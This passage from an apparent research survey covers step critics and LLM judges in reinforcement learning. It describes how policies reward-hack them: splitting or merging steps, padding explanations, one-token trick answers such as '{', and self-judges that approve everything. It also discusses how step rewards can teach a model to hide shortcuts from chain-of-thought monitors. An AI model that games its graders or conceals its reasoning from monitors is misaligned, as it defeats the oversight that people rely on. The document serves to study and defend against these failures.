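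Selective advantage led to splitting for a different reason. The critic struggled with long solutions and rejected few of their steps, so bad steps in successful solutions kept their credit. The formula penalises a step in a failed solution only if the critic rejects it, which implies that a wrong solution long enough to confuse the critic can also avoid penalties on most of its steps. Rahman and colleagues controlled the growth with a penalty on steps, but they don't give its formula.

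Under the global step reward, the policy instead merged everything into one step. Each correct step in a solution of n steps earns 1/n, so a single correct step earns 1. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one written in five steps and one in a single step:

| | Five-step solution | One-step solution |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each step | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| After standardising all six values | −0.45 | +2.24 |
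| First step, after adding later steps | −2.24 | +2.24 |

Both versions are mathematically correct, but the step reward pushes the policy away from the five-step one. Merging can also hide mistakes. The critic still tried to divide the merged block into parts, but it usually marked the first part as correct, which was enough for the policy to keep a positive advantage. The remedy was again a step penalty. Since splitting requires a penalty on too many steps and merging requires one on too few, a designer has to know which behavior the reward formula encourages before choosing a penalty.

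### Training where the true quality is known

Test scores collapsed, which exposed the appended problems. If the reward is for good reasoning rather than right answers, there is usually no such test, so a rising reward could mean either progress or an exploit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a program can compute the true quality of the reasons a policy gives.

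The task is to explain access decisions. A set of rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role, the tool and the destination. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to check them all. For each decision, the program finds the smallest sets of features that fix the outcome whatever values the other features take. An explanation cites some features, and its exact reward is the harmonic mean of two quantities:

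- Precision is the share of cited features that belong to any of these smallest sets.
- Recall is the largest share of any one set that the explanation covers.

The program deducts points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose the rules block a request because of three features. An explanation scores 1 if it cites exactly those three. If it also cites five others, recall is still 1, but precision falls to 3/8 and the score to 0.55.

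Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of flawed verifier. The first checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. The second, a "sufficiency" verifier, checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so it gives the padded explanation above full marks. The third measures recall but ignores precision. The fourth randomly flips whether a feature counts as cited, the fifth does not distinguish between related features, and the sixth uses a set of rules with one missing. The seventh uses a language model to identify which features the explanation cites.

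Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations that differ in true quality, with ties counting as half. A verifier that prefers the worse explanation in 10 of 100 pairs and ties on another 20 has a selection error of (10 + 10) ÷ 100 = 0.20. A perfect verifier scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5. The researchers also recorded whether each verifier, on average, scored explanations above their true quality (optimistic) or below it (pessimistic).

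The policy was a 4B model fine-tuned to write explanations, which had an average true quality of 0.731 on rules held out of training. The model then went through 150 updates against each verifier with an algorithm close to GRPO. Where the table gives two results, they come from two random seeds.

| Verifier used as the reward | Selection error | True quality after training | Updates with no signal |
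|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Random flips, 5% | 0.043 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Random flips, 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Random flips, 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Related features confused | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| One rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
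| Language model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

The judge's selection error was measured on the training cases and the other figures on a separate set of test explanations, so they are only roughly comparable.

In the first sufficiency run, the measured reward reached 0.940 on the held-out rules while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations by citing more features. The average rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became slightly shorter, so a length check would have missed the padding. The recall-only verifier, which is optimistic for a different reason, also led to padding.

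Random flips at a rate of 15% did about as much harm as the sufficiency verifier. But the noisy reward was only 0.52 and 0.35 at the end of the two runs, so anyone monitoring it would have seen a problem, whereas the sufficiency reward was 1.00 and 0.99.

The outcome-only reward failed differently, because nearly every explanation already stated the right decision. Whole groups therefore earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 updates had no learning signal. The verifiers that confused related features or lacked a rule did little or no harm. The verifier that lacked a rule scored explanations far below their true quality, but it still ranked most of them correctly, and GRPO uses only the relative scores within a group.

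The language model judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, initially scored the policy's explanations at 0.884 when their true quality was 0.731. Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the policy to exploit this error, but the judge's low selection error suggested that it would not, and the run ended level with training on the exact reward. This was a single run, and the judge only had to identify the features that an explanation cited, while a program did the rest of the scoring. Finding an invalid step in a proof is much harder, so this result provides little evidence about critics that check proofs.

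The researchers fitted a formula to the runs:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Damage is the true quality lost compared with training on the exact reward, s is the selection error, and u is the share of updates with a learning signal. The constant β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the same selection error causes 2.3 times as much damage with an optimistic verifier. With the figures in the table, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.208 × 82/150 = 0.21 for the first sufficiency run, where the actual loss was 0.20. For the outcome-only run it gives 0.08, about half the actual loss.

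When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, two base models and several other changes, the sufficiency verifier did less damage. It lowered true quality in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven, but the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. None of the several explanations they tested, including the numerical precision of the weights and the number of trainable parameters, accounted for the gap. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage than other verifiers with the same selection error, but the estimate is too uncertain to establish how much more.

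One replication suggests that a policy needs some skill before it can exploit a verifier. A weak starting version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini lost only 0.017, which could be chance, while a better-trained starting version lost 0.087.

The task is narrow, with ten features that take fixed sets of values, two possible decisions and no chain of deductions. The researchers also trained no model larger than 4B parameters. A step critic for mathematics has no exact reward to compare with, but estimating selection error requires only pairs of outputs whose correct ranking is known. Researchers could therefore estimate it from human-labelled solutions before they train a policy.

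### Strings that fool a judge

Language model judges also accept outputs that don't attempt the task. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that compare a policy's answer with a correct one. Many accepted a single punctuation mark, or an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that such strings reached false-positive rates of 80% to 90%, and lists GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 among the affected judges.

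Newer judges vary in how easily trick answers fool them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried 14 kinds of trick answer on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 84.7% of the problems, but accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B, released the same year, accepted each trick answer on at most 1.5% of the problems.

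These rates show what a judge would reward, but not what a policy will write. Lyu and colleagues combine the two in a quantity they call exposure, the expected number of rewarded trick answers per update:

exposure = solutions per update × share that use the trick × the judge's false-positive rate

The runs sampled 256 solutions per update. If a policy answers "{" 2% of the time and the judge accepts that answer on 63% of problems, the judge will accept an average of about 3.2 such answers per update (256 × 0.02 × 0.63).

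Their policy, a 1.5B Qwen model, produced any of the 14 patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 solutions, an exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted them all. The researchers therefore taught it the patterns by fine-tuning it on data in which each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They then trained it with GRPO for 300 updates, with the judge's verdict as the only reward.

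They ran this 36 times with seven judges, including three runs without the tricks in the fine-tuning data. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of accepted wrong answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The table compares ways of predicting exploitation before training. The AUROC figures, from 24 runs with four of the judges, measure how well each predictor ranks exploited patterns above the rest.

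| Predictor | First exploited pattern predicted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Share of solutions alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's low accuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot name a pattern | 0.379 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the more accurate judges were exploited slightly more often. For example, R1-Distill-Verifier judged 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. But the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

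The 14 tricks together had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a policy would normally meet. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests with only two tricks each, making up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted the policy would exploit one trick, while either the false-positive rate or the policy's habits predicted the other. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs, but in three of them the other trick had taken over by the end of training.

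All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, because a false reward produces a larger advantage there. With eight solutions per group, each accepted solution has an advantage of about 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of them, but only 0.7 if it accepts 64%. GRPO gives more weight to rare successes, which helps a policy learn from its few right answers to a hard problem but also amplifies a rare exploit.

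The study covers one small policy, problems with whole-number answers, and judges that check answers rather than steps. Exposure also requires a list of patterns to count. *ScalePRM*'s policy began appending solved problems on its own, and a list of trick strings would not have included that behavior.

### Defences

Blocking a single pattern does little to stop a policy from exploiting the critic. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited first, and the policy exploited a different one only 10 and 20 updates later than before.

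Training the judge on trick answers helps more. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that this greatly reduced false positives. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), policies trained with GRPO against an ordinary judge averaged 655 false positives per run. With a judge hardened against adversarial tokens, the average over ten seeds fell to 42.

Hardening the judge also removes the absurd exploits, which a person would notice at a glance, and leaves ordinary errors of the kind that critics already miss. In one run with the ordinary judge, the policy was writing gibberish by update 167, which the judge accepted after inventing an answer for it. From update 169, the policy also earned rewards for empty solutions. With the hardened judge, the few false positives were coherent mathematics containing a mistake. One solution reduced 600° to 240° but placed the angle in the fourth quadrant instead of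 the third.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* found that asking the judge to reason before its verdict did not reliably help. Similarly, in *ScalePRM*, appended problems fooled the critic that wrote rationales. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced false positives, but a step critic needs to see the problem. The safest judge in Lyu and colleagues' experiments was xVerify, a small discriminative verifier. No trick fooled it on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. But it only compares final answers, so it cannot replace a step critic.

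Where exact checks exist, they can replace part of the critic's judgment. For *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents in simulated phone apps, researchers compared two verifiers on 450 hand-labelled attempts. When a language model judged alone, only 53% of the attempts it accepted were successful. The figure was 99% for a verifier that checked exact fields with a program and used a language model only for free text. GenPRM, a step critic, similarly runs a program to check each step.

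### Pressure on the reasoning that monitors read

Step rewards also put optimisation pressure on the reasoning text that people and automated monitors read for signs of misbehaviour, a problem that better judging may not remove. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, but warns that changes in training may weaken it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explains that a model that intends to cheat is easier to monitor if the intention appears in its reasoning.

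Unlike an outcome reward, a step reward can depend directly on whether the policy says it is guessing or taking a shortcut. If a critic penalises steps that say this, the policy can avoid the penalty by solving the problem properly or by taking the same shortcut without mentioning it. The critic may be unable to tell these apart, in which case both earn the same reward.

In successful solutions, TP-GRPO (He et al.) lowers the advantage of work that the policy itself flags as mistaken. This unintentionally gives the policy a reason to flag fewer errors as well as to make fewer. The incentive follows from the reward's design and is not a finding from the paper's experiment.

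In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for large reinforcement learning runs. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Graders can still penalise a model for exploiting its environment, but they have to judge this from the model's actions.

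Following such a rule takes care. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning during some of the training of recent models, and argued that this had not damaged monitoring. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, mostly agrees with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Accidental exposure in some training runs is a milder test than a reward aimed at every step, so this evidence doesn't settle how much pressure a step critic would exert.

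The case for rewarding sound steps is that checking only answers leaves bad reasoning uncorrected and can even encourage it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car." A program checked only whether the rule labelled the given trains correctly, so a list such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" also passed. GPT-5-mini submitted no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort.

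Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a model, one with this check and one with a stricter check. The stricter check also renamed the trains, so that a real rule would still work but a list would not. The first copy increasingly relied on lists, while the second did not. Because the stricter check uses only the final answer, it removed a bad method without rewarding or penalizing the chain of thought. Few mathematics problems allow such a test. Changing the numbers in 16/64 would expose the invalid cancelling in Solution A, but only if the method is written as a general rule.

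Arunkumar and colleagues provide more direct support for rewarding reasons. In their experiment, the exact reward improved the policy's explanations and the outcome-only reward did not. But they measured only whether the explanations were right about the access rules. A policy could explain the rules perfectly without revealing how it reached its own answer, which is what a monitor needs to know.

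For reasoning models, one compromise is to hide the exploratory chain of thought from the critic and let it judge only the solution that follows. Training against the critic then mainly shapes text written for a reader. The critic can still reject a solution that shows the policy cancelling the 6s in 16/64, but it cannot detect that bad method if the policy writes only the correct step "16/64 = 1/4".

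## Should a separate critic be trained alongside the policy?

A frozen critic can become less useful even if the policy never exploits it. Suppose a critic learned from solutions full of arithmetic slips. Reinforcement learning removes most of these slips, and the remaining mistakes are kinds the critic rarely saw, such as applying a theorem where its conditions don't hold. The critic then misses a larger share of the policy's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi's survey showed that a verifier can reject a much smaller share of wrong solutions when a stronger model writes them.

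Researchers can instead keep training the critic on the policy's latest solutions, but they need labels for those solutions, and wrong labels can teach the critic to accept the policy's mistakes. Suppose a policy starts to cancel digits, as in Solution A. If a person marks the step as wrong, the critic learns to reject it. If the label depends on the final answer, or on a vote among critiques that mostly accept the step, the critic learns to accept it. Its rewards then make the policy cancel digits more often.

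### Taking turns

*RL Tango* (2025), by Zha and colleagues, trains a policy and a separate generative critic by turns. Both are 7B Qwen models, but the critic starts from a general-purpose model that is weaker at mathematics than the policy. The procedure is:

1. The policy learns from 113,000 problems with worked solutions to put tags around its steps. The critic gets 40 updates of its own, so that it knows the format and is reasonably accurate before its verdicts affect the policy.
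2. The policy writes five solutions to each problem, and a program compares their answers with the known one.
3. The critic reads each solution, writes an analysis and a verdict for every step, and then judges the solution as a whole.
4. GRPO updates the policy with a mixture of outcome and step rewards.
5. After every three policy updates, the critic gets one. It earns 1 if its judgement of the whole solution agrees with the answer check, plus up to 0.8 for following the format.

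The policy's outcome reward and the critic's labels both come from known answers, but nothing outside the two models checks the verdicts on individual steps.

An example from the paper shows what this reward can miss. The task is to count the integers n for which √[(log n² − (log n)²) ÷ (log n − 3)] is a real number. The policy answers 1000, but the correct answer is 901. The critic accepts the first ten of the 17 steps, rejects the other seven and judges the solution incorrect, which earns it the full reward for correctness.

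However, the first step the critic rejects is correct. That step only divides the possible values of log n into intervals, and the critic objects that an integer cannot lie between 0 and 1, confusing n with log n. The next step contains the first real mistake, but the critic rejects it because of the same confusion. The critic then correctly identifies two sign errors, but claims that the right count is 899. A critique without these mistakes would not have received a higher reward.

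Early in training, most of the policy's solutions were incorrect, so the critic soon learned to call everything incorrect. Zha and colleagues fixed this by weighting correct and incorrect solutions each by one over the square root of their frequency. If 80% of solutions are incorrect, a correct one counts twice as much as an incorrect one.

RL Tango computes the policy's advantage as (1 − α) × A + α × S, where A comes from the final answer and S from the step verdicts. In its main experiments with GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and decays towards 0.001. Rahman and colleagues later borrowed the formula as their global step reward, but fixed α at 0.2.

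With α at 0.1, the step rewards can contribute almost as much to the advantage as the outcome does, because S adds up over many steps. For example, suppose a group has one correct and one incorrect solution, each 17 steps long, and the critic accepts every step of the correct one but rejects the last seven of the incorrect one. At the first step of the correct solution, S is about 8.7, so the step rewards contribute 0.87 to the advantage, compared with 0.90 from the outcome. With α at 0.001, the step rewards contribute 0.009 and the outcome 0.999.

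Step rewards therefore steer the policy mainly at the beginning of training. Zha and colleagues chose this schedule to make exploitation less likely later. But it also means the policy would be little affected if the critic became unreliable near the end, so the results provide little evidence about whether updating keeps a critic trustworthy through a long run.

### Gains with a weak critic

After 200 updates, the policy trained with the critic averaged 46.1% on five sets of competition problems, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with known answers alone and 25.8% before reinforcement learning. The critic gave similar gains with two other reinforcement learning algorithms, from 37.2% to 46.7% and from 37.1% to 46.9%. On four sets of questions outside mathematics, the average was 61.1% with the critic and 57.6% with GRPO alone.

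Some of the headline figures are based on few problems. Accuracy on AIME 2025 doubled from three problems solved to six, with one attempt per problem. The average gain is less likely to come from a lucky run because gains were similar with three algorithms, though Zha and colleagues don't report how much results vary across training seeds.

The critic scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for a prompted general-purpose Qwen model of the same size. Although trained without step labels, it also beat the best open PRM of that size in the paper's comparison (42.1). But later critics of similar size score above 60, so this one was poor at locating errors.

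A nine-point gain from such a critic is surprising. When Rahman and colleagues used the same formula with a frozen critic that scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, step rewards added almost nothing beyond the gain from the critic's final verdict. Updating the critic might explain the difference, but so might RL Tango's use of known answers or its decaying weight. Rahman and colleagues' fixed weight also let the policy increase its reward by merging its steps.

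### Is updating what helped?

*RL Tango* compares its method with PRIME, which trains a discriminative PRM alongside the policy. After 300 updates, PRIME averaged 44.8% on the five sets and RL Tango averaged 49.5%. Zha and colleagues attribute the difference to their policy and critic improving together. But PRIME also updates its critic, so the difference is better evidence for written critiques, or for training the critic by reinforcement learning, than for updating the critic alongside the policy.

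A more direct test of updating the critic used the simple task of joining the last letters of a list of words. For example, "cat, sun, red" becomes "tnd". Each step extracts one letter, so a program can label every step. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters.

The policy did best when it and the critic both kept learning. The critic's step verdicts also became more accurate, although it was rewarded only for its final judgement. The critic soon stopped improving when the policy was held fixed. A policy trained with a fixed critic made no progress for 20 updates and ended up worse than one trained with no critic.

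The frozen critic in this last experiment was inaccurate from the start. It had received only a few dozen updates, mainly to learn the format, on lists of two to four words, and it then had to judge lists of up to ten. The result therefore shows that a bad critic can be worse than none, but not that frozen critics go stale. To measure staleness, one would train a critic until it was accurate, freeze one copy, keep updating another, and compare the policies trained with each.

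In *ScalePRM*, Rahman and colleagues trained the same base policy with a frozen critic, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives average accuracy on the five test sets common to both papers.

| | RL Tango, updated critic | *ScalePRM*, frozen critic |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.8 | 34.6 |
| Known answers only | 37.0 | 45.2 |
| With the critic | 46.1, or 49.5 after longer training | 48.9 |

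The final scores are within a point of each other. RL Tango improved more over its known-answer baseline, but that baseline was much lower. The table shows that a policy can reach this level even when the critic isn't updated, but not which approach is better, because *ScalePRM*'s critic was twice as large and its policy learned from different worked solutions and far fewer problems.

### Solvers and planted errors

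Some fields allow richer checks than comparing answers with a known list. *StepORLM* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8B policy for operations research, where the task is to turn a description of a planning problem into equations and constraints that a solver program can optimise. A generative critic reviews the whole formulation once it is complete, because one part's correctness can depend on another. For example, the constraint x ≤ 40 may be correct if x is the number of crates but wrong if x is the number of boxes inside them.

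Zhou and colleagues improve the policy and critic over several rounds. In each round, an external solver checks the outcome and the critic assesses the reasoning. They combine this feedback to update the policy with a weighted form of DPO, which gives some pairs of outputs more influence than others. They also use both kinds of feedback to refine the critic.

The solver serves as the fixed reference here, but it only finds the best solution to the equations it receives. It doesn't check whether they match the problem description. Even comparing the result with a known optimum would miss some errors. For example, if a formulation omits a 500 kg limit and the best plan weighs only 300 kg, the optimum is still correct. The critic should reject that formulation, but neither the solver nor the known optimum provides a label for that judgment.

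StepORLM beat larger general models and earlier specialised ones on six benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues report that the initial supervised fine-tuning accounts for the largest part of the improvement and that the later rounds add steady gains. On the hardest benchmarks, scores sometimes fell from one round to the next. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to small test sets and to a shift in the policy's errors from the structure of a formulation to its code. A critic frozen after the first round would have had to judge a growing share of coding errors as training went on, and staleness should matter most under that kind of shift.

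Operations research may not need a separate critic. *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) trains a model on the feedback a solver produces when it runs the model's own formulations. This gives detailed supervision without an evaluator or known answers. It improved accuracy over training on outcomes alone, both for general models and for models already specialised in operations research.

Another way to label new steps is to create the errors on purpose. In Self-Play Critic (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one model plants errors for another to find. Since the location of each change is known, nobody has to find the mistake to train the critic. If the first model gets a higher reward when the critic misses an error, training also pushes it toward the kinds of errors the critic currently overlooks.

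But the planted step must really be wrong. Replacing "divide above and below by 16" with "divide above and below by 8, then by 2" changes the first step of Solution B without making it invalid. A critic that learned to reject the new version would get worse. Such a game therefore needs a check on the planted errors, for example by a person or by comparing continuations with a known answer. The errors should also resemble the policy's own, because a critic could become good at finding planted errors and still miss ordinary mistakes.

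### Freezing a verifier that shares the policy's weights

The clearest reported drop in performance from freezing the verifier is in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026), but that verifier isn't a separate critic. One model, with the same weights, both solves problems and judges answers. To judge an answer, it reads the problem and the proposed answer, substitutes the answer back into the problem's conditions, and gives a verdict of true or false. It has no access to known answers and does not judge reasoning steps.

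The model answers each problem 64 times, and the share of votes for the most common answer decides what happens next:

| Share of votes | Label for the solutions | Training for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60% | The most common answer | Its verdicts should agree with this answer |
| 40% to 60% | The most common answer | None |
| Below 40% | The most popular answer that the verifier accepts | Its verdicts should agree with the answer it helped to choose |

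Suppose 20 of the 64 solutions give the answer 12, 15 give 9, and the rest are scattered. The top answer has only 31% of the votes, so the verifier checks each of the five most common answers eight times. An answer must pass more than half of its checks. If 12 passes three and 9 passes six, 9 becomes the label because it is the most common answer that passed. Solutions that reached 9 earn a reward, and so do the checks that accepted it. If 9 is wrong, the model learns the same mistake as both solver and verifier.

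Li and colleagues justify this design by measuring what they call the verification-generation gap. On problems where solutions showed little agreement, choosing answers with the verifier gave labels up to about five percentage points more accurate than majority voting. The advantage disappeared when solutions agreed more. They therefore use the verifier's choices only where it beats majority voting, and also train it on answers that most solutions agree on.

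When Li and colleagues stopped updating the verifier, a 4B policy did worse on all five benchmarks they tested. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 18.2% to 9.8%, and the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts fell from 47.0% to 28.8%. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35% during training, which they attribute to the policy improving while the verifier stayed at the base model's level.

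The 8.4-point drop on AIME 2025 from removing the verifier's updates is hard to interpret because the verifier and policy share weights. Those updates also change the policy, so removing them takes away the policy's practice in checking as well as a better verifier. Chen and colleagues found that such practice can improve problem solving by itself, so some of the drop may come from losing it. The updates also taught the verifier to follow its output format, which a frozen verifier can't learn.

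This verifier would also go stale in a different way from a step critic. It doesn't see the solution, so an unfamiliar style of reasoning can't mislead it. Only the proposed answers change, perhaps because the wrong ones become more plausible. A step critic has to read everything the policy writes, so freezing it might hurt its accuracy more.

The experiment does show that updates can help even when many labels are wrong. Late in training, about 70% of the labels were right. The full method averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 31.3% for the untrained model and 45.6% for GRPO with known answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for models that generated all their own supervision. Their performance rose, then levelled off below the level reached by training with true labels, although one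 12B model came close. Training can also collapse when the policy and verifier share weights and labels.

### Labels from running the program

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compares a frozen judge with one that learns from real outcomes. In the first experiment, which is small enough to run on a laptop, the task is to find a program that reproduces the outputs of a hidden one. The hidden program consists of four operations from a list of six, such as "add 1", "double" and "square". A candidate program's true reward is the share of eight test inputs on which its output matches the hidden program's.

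The judge is a simple statistical formula that predicts this reward without running the program. It uses the program's length and how often each operation and each pair of neighbouring operations occurs. It starts with 1,000 labelled random programs for each task. In each of ten rounds, it scores 512 new candidates, and the 32 with the highest scores are selected. In one version, the researchers run these 32 programs, add the true results to the judge's data and refit the judge. In the other, the judge stays frozen.

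Over 60 tasks, the average true reward of the selected programs rose from 0.154 to 0.306 with the updated judge and fell to 0.125 with the frozen one. The updated judge's average error on the programs it picked fell from 0.101 to 0.075. The labels are especially useful because they cover the programs the judge overrates.

No policy in the experiment learns from the judge, and each round draws a fresh pool of candidates, so a frozen judge should do about equally well in every round. Its fall may be chance. The rise supports adding true labels, but the fall doesn't show that a frozen critic deteriorates as a policy changes.

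A later experiment in the same paper does include a changing policy. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a 1.5B model with GRPO to write Python programs. The reward was a similar formula over features of the code, fitted to 1,600 programs with known test results. In two of the runs, they refitted the formula every 25 updates on 10% of the policy's recent programs, with labels either from a language model or from running the tests. The table shows the results after 400 updates.

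| Reward during training | Measured reward at the end | True reward at the end | Best true reward during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen formula | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Updated with a language model's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results for every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The policy trained against the frozen formula ended up writing programs of about 17 tokens that scored well but rarely worked. Updating the formula with a language model's labels closed about two thirds of the gap between this run and the one updated with test results, even though the labels were off by 0.32 on average.

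Even the run rewarded directly by test results finished well below its best point, so errors in the formula cannot explain the whole decline in the other runs. There was also only one run of each kind. The formula's measured error on newly tested programs did not track how far its reward exceeded the true reward, so it was not a reliable warning that the formula needed repair.

The choice of programs to label also matters, but when labels are limited, the evidence is mixed on whether to label those the critic currently rewards. In a larger version of the toy task, 300 labels on programs that the judge had picked helped more than 3,000 on random programs. With human-written Python programs and one judge for all problems, labels on random programs did at least as well.

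All these judges are far simpler than a generative step critic. They write no rationale, they score a complete program, and fitting them to new labels takes only a small calculation. The paper's nearest test of a generative judge used Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored programs without running them. Showing it a record of its past mistakes raised its average error from 0.352 to 0.397. Training a small model to correct its scores, using test results and features of the code, reduced the error to 0.146. Neither change improved the choice of programs, mainly because the judge's first choice was already perfect on 34 of the 40 problems.

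Mathematical reasoning also has no equivalent of running the tests, because neither a program nor an answer key would lead an updated critic to reject the cancelling in Solution A. Shao and colleagues came closer to such a check by using experts' grades of proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2.

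## What happens when the policy supplies its own reward?

When the policy judges its own work, every update that changes how it solves problems can also change how it judges solutions, whereas a separate critic changes only when researchers update it. The average reward can then rise because the solutions got better or because the policy scored them more leniently, and researchers can't tell which from the reward alone.

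Most self-verification methods avoid this by using an outside check. RISE scores both the policy's solutions and its verifications against known answers, and DeepSeekMath-V2 tests whether the faults its verifier reports are real. Experiments that weaken or remove these outside checks show more clearly what can go wrong.

### Two ways to raise the reward

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes solution y to a problem, and R(y) the score it then gives that solution, such as the probability that its critique ends in "correct". Both depend on the same weights. The expected self-assigned score is

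J = Σ π(y) × R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible solutions. Training changes the weights in the direction that raises J fastest, called the gradient and written ∇. By the product rule, it has two terms:

∇J = Σ R(y) × ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) × ∇R(y)

The first term, the ordinary reinforcement learning term, makes highly scored solutions more likely. This improves the policy as long as better solutions get higher scores. The second term raises the scores of the solutions that the policy already writes. With a frozen critic, R doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so the second term is zero.

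Suppose a policy solves 30% of problems, and approves 90% of its right solutions and 40% of its wrong ones. Its average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. The table compares several ways to raise it.

| | Right solutions | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 90% | 40% | 0.55 |
| Slightly better solving | 40% | 90% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Slightly more lenient judging | 30% | 90% | 50% | 0.62 |
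| Perfect solving | 100% | 90% | 40% | 0.90 |
| Wrong solutions approved as often as right ones | 30% | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |

Becoming ten points more lenient towards wrong solutions raises the reward more than becoming ten points better at solving. The incentive to be lenient is strongest on hard problems, because most solutions to them are wrong. Leniency also weakens the first term. In the last row, right and wrong solutions receive the same reward on average, so the reward no longer pushes the policy towards right ones.

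### Why blocking the second term isn't enough

The training program can easily remove the second term by treating each score as a fixed number, as GRPO normally does, and giving the judge's own text no reward for a verdict of "correct". But the first term still changes the weights that the judge uses.

For a small update based on one solution y, the change in the judge's score for any solution y′ is roughly

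change in R(y′) ≈ η × A(y) × [∇R(y′) · ∇log π(y)]

where η is the learning rate and A(y) is the advantage of y. The product in brackets measures how far the weight changes that make y more likely also raise the score of y′. It is zero for every pair of solutions if the policy and judge use separate weights, but there is no reason for it to be zero when they share them.

Suppose an update makes the policy more likely to take the invalid step of cancelling the 6s in 16/64. The same weights generate the judge's rationale, so the judge may also become more likely to call this step valid. The formula doesn't favour leniency in general, and an update could also make the judge stricter or less consistent. But if no part of the reward depends on the judge being right, nothing corrects the change.

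Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured this side effect in a model that generates images and judges whether they match a prompt. They blocked the gradient through the judge's score. Before training, they collected pairs of good and bad images for the same prompts, then had the judge rescore them during training. The probability that the judge scored the good image higher fell from 0.812 to 0.630 when the judge shared the policy's changing weights, but stayed at 0.812 when it kept the original weights.

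The fall to 0.630 shows that the judge became worse at telling good images from bad ones, although training never rewarded it for changing its verdicts. If the judge had only raised every score by the same amount, its ranking of the pairs would not have changed.

### Approving everything

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B policy to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points about Paris and do not use the word 'travel'". Another model turned each prompt into a checklist. The policy wrote a response and then judged whether the response met each item. A response that met more items earned a higher reward.

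The researchers tested the policy on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. When they trained the policy and judge together on the judge's own reward, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% after 400 updates, while the measured reward rose. They attribute this to "always-yes collapse", in which the judge approves nearly every item of every response. The results are consistent with that explanation, but they could also occur if the policy had learned to exploit particular weaknesses in its judge.

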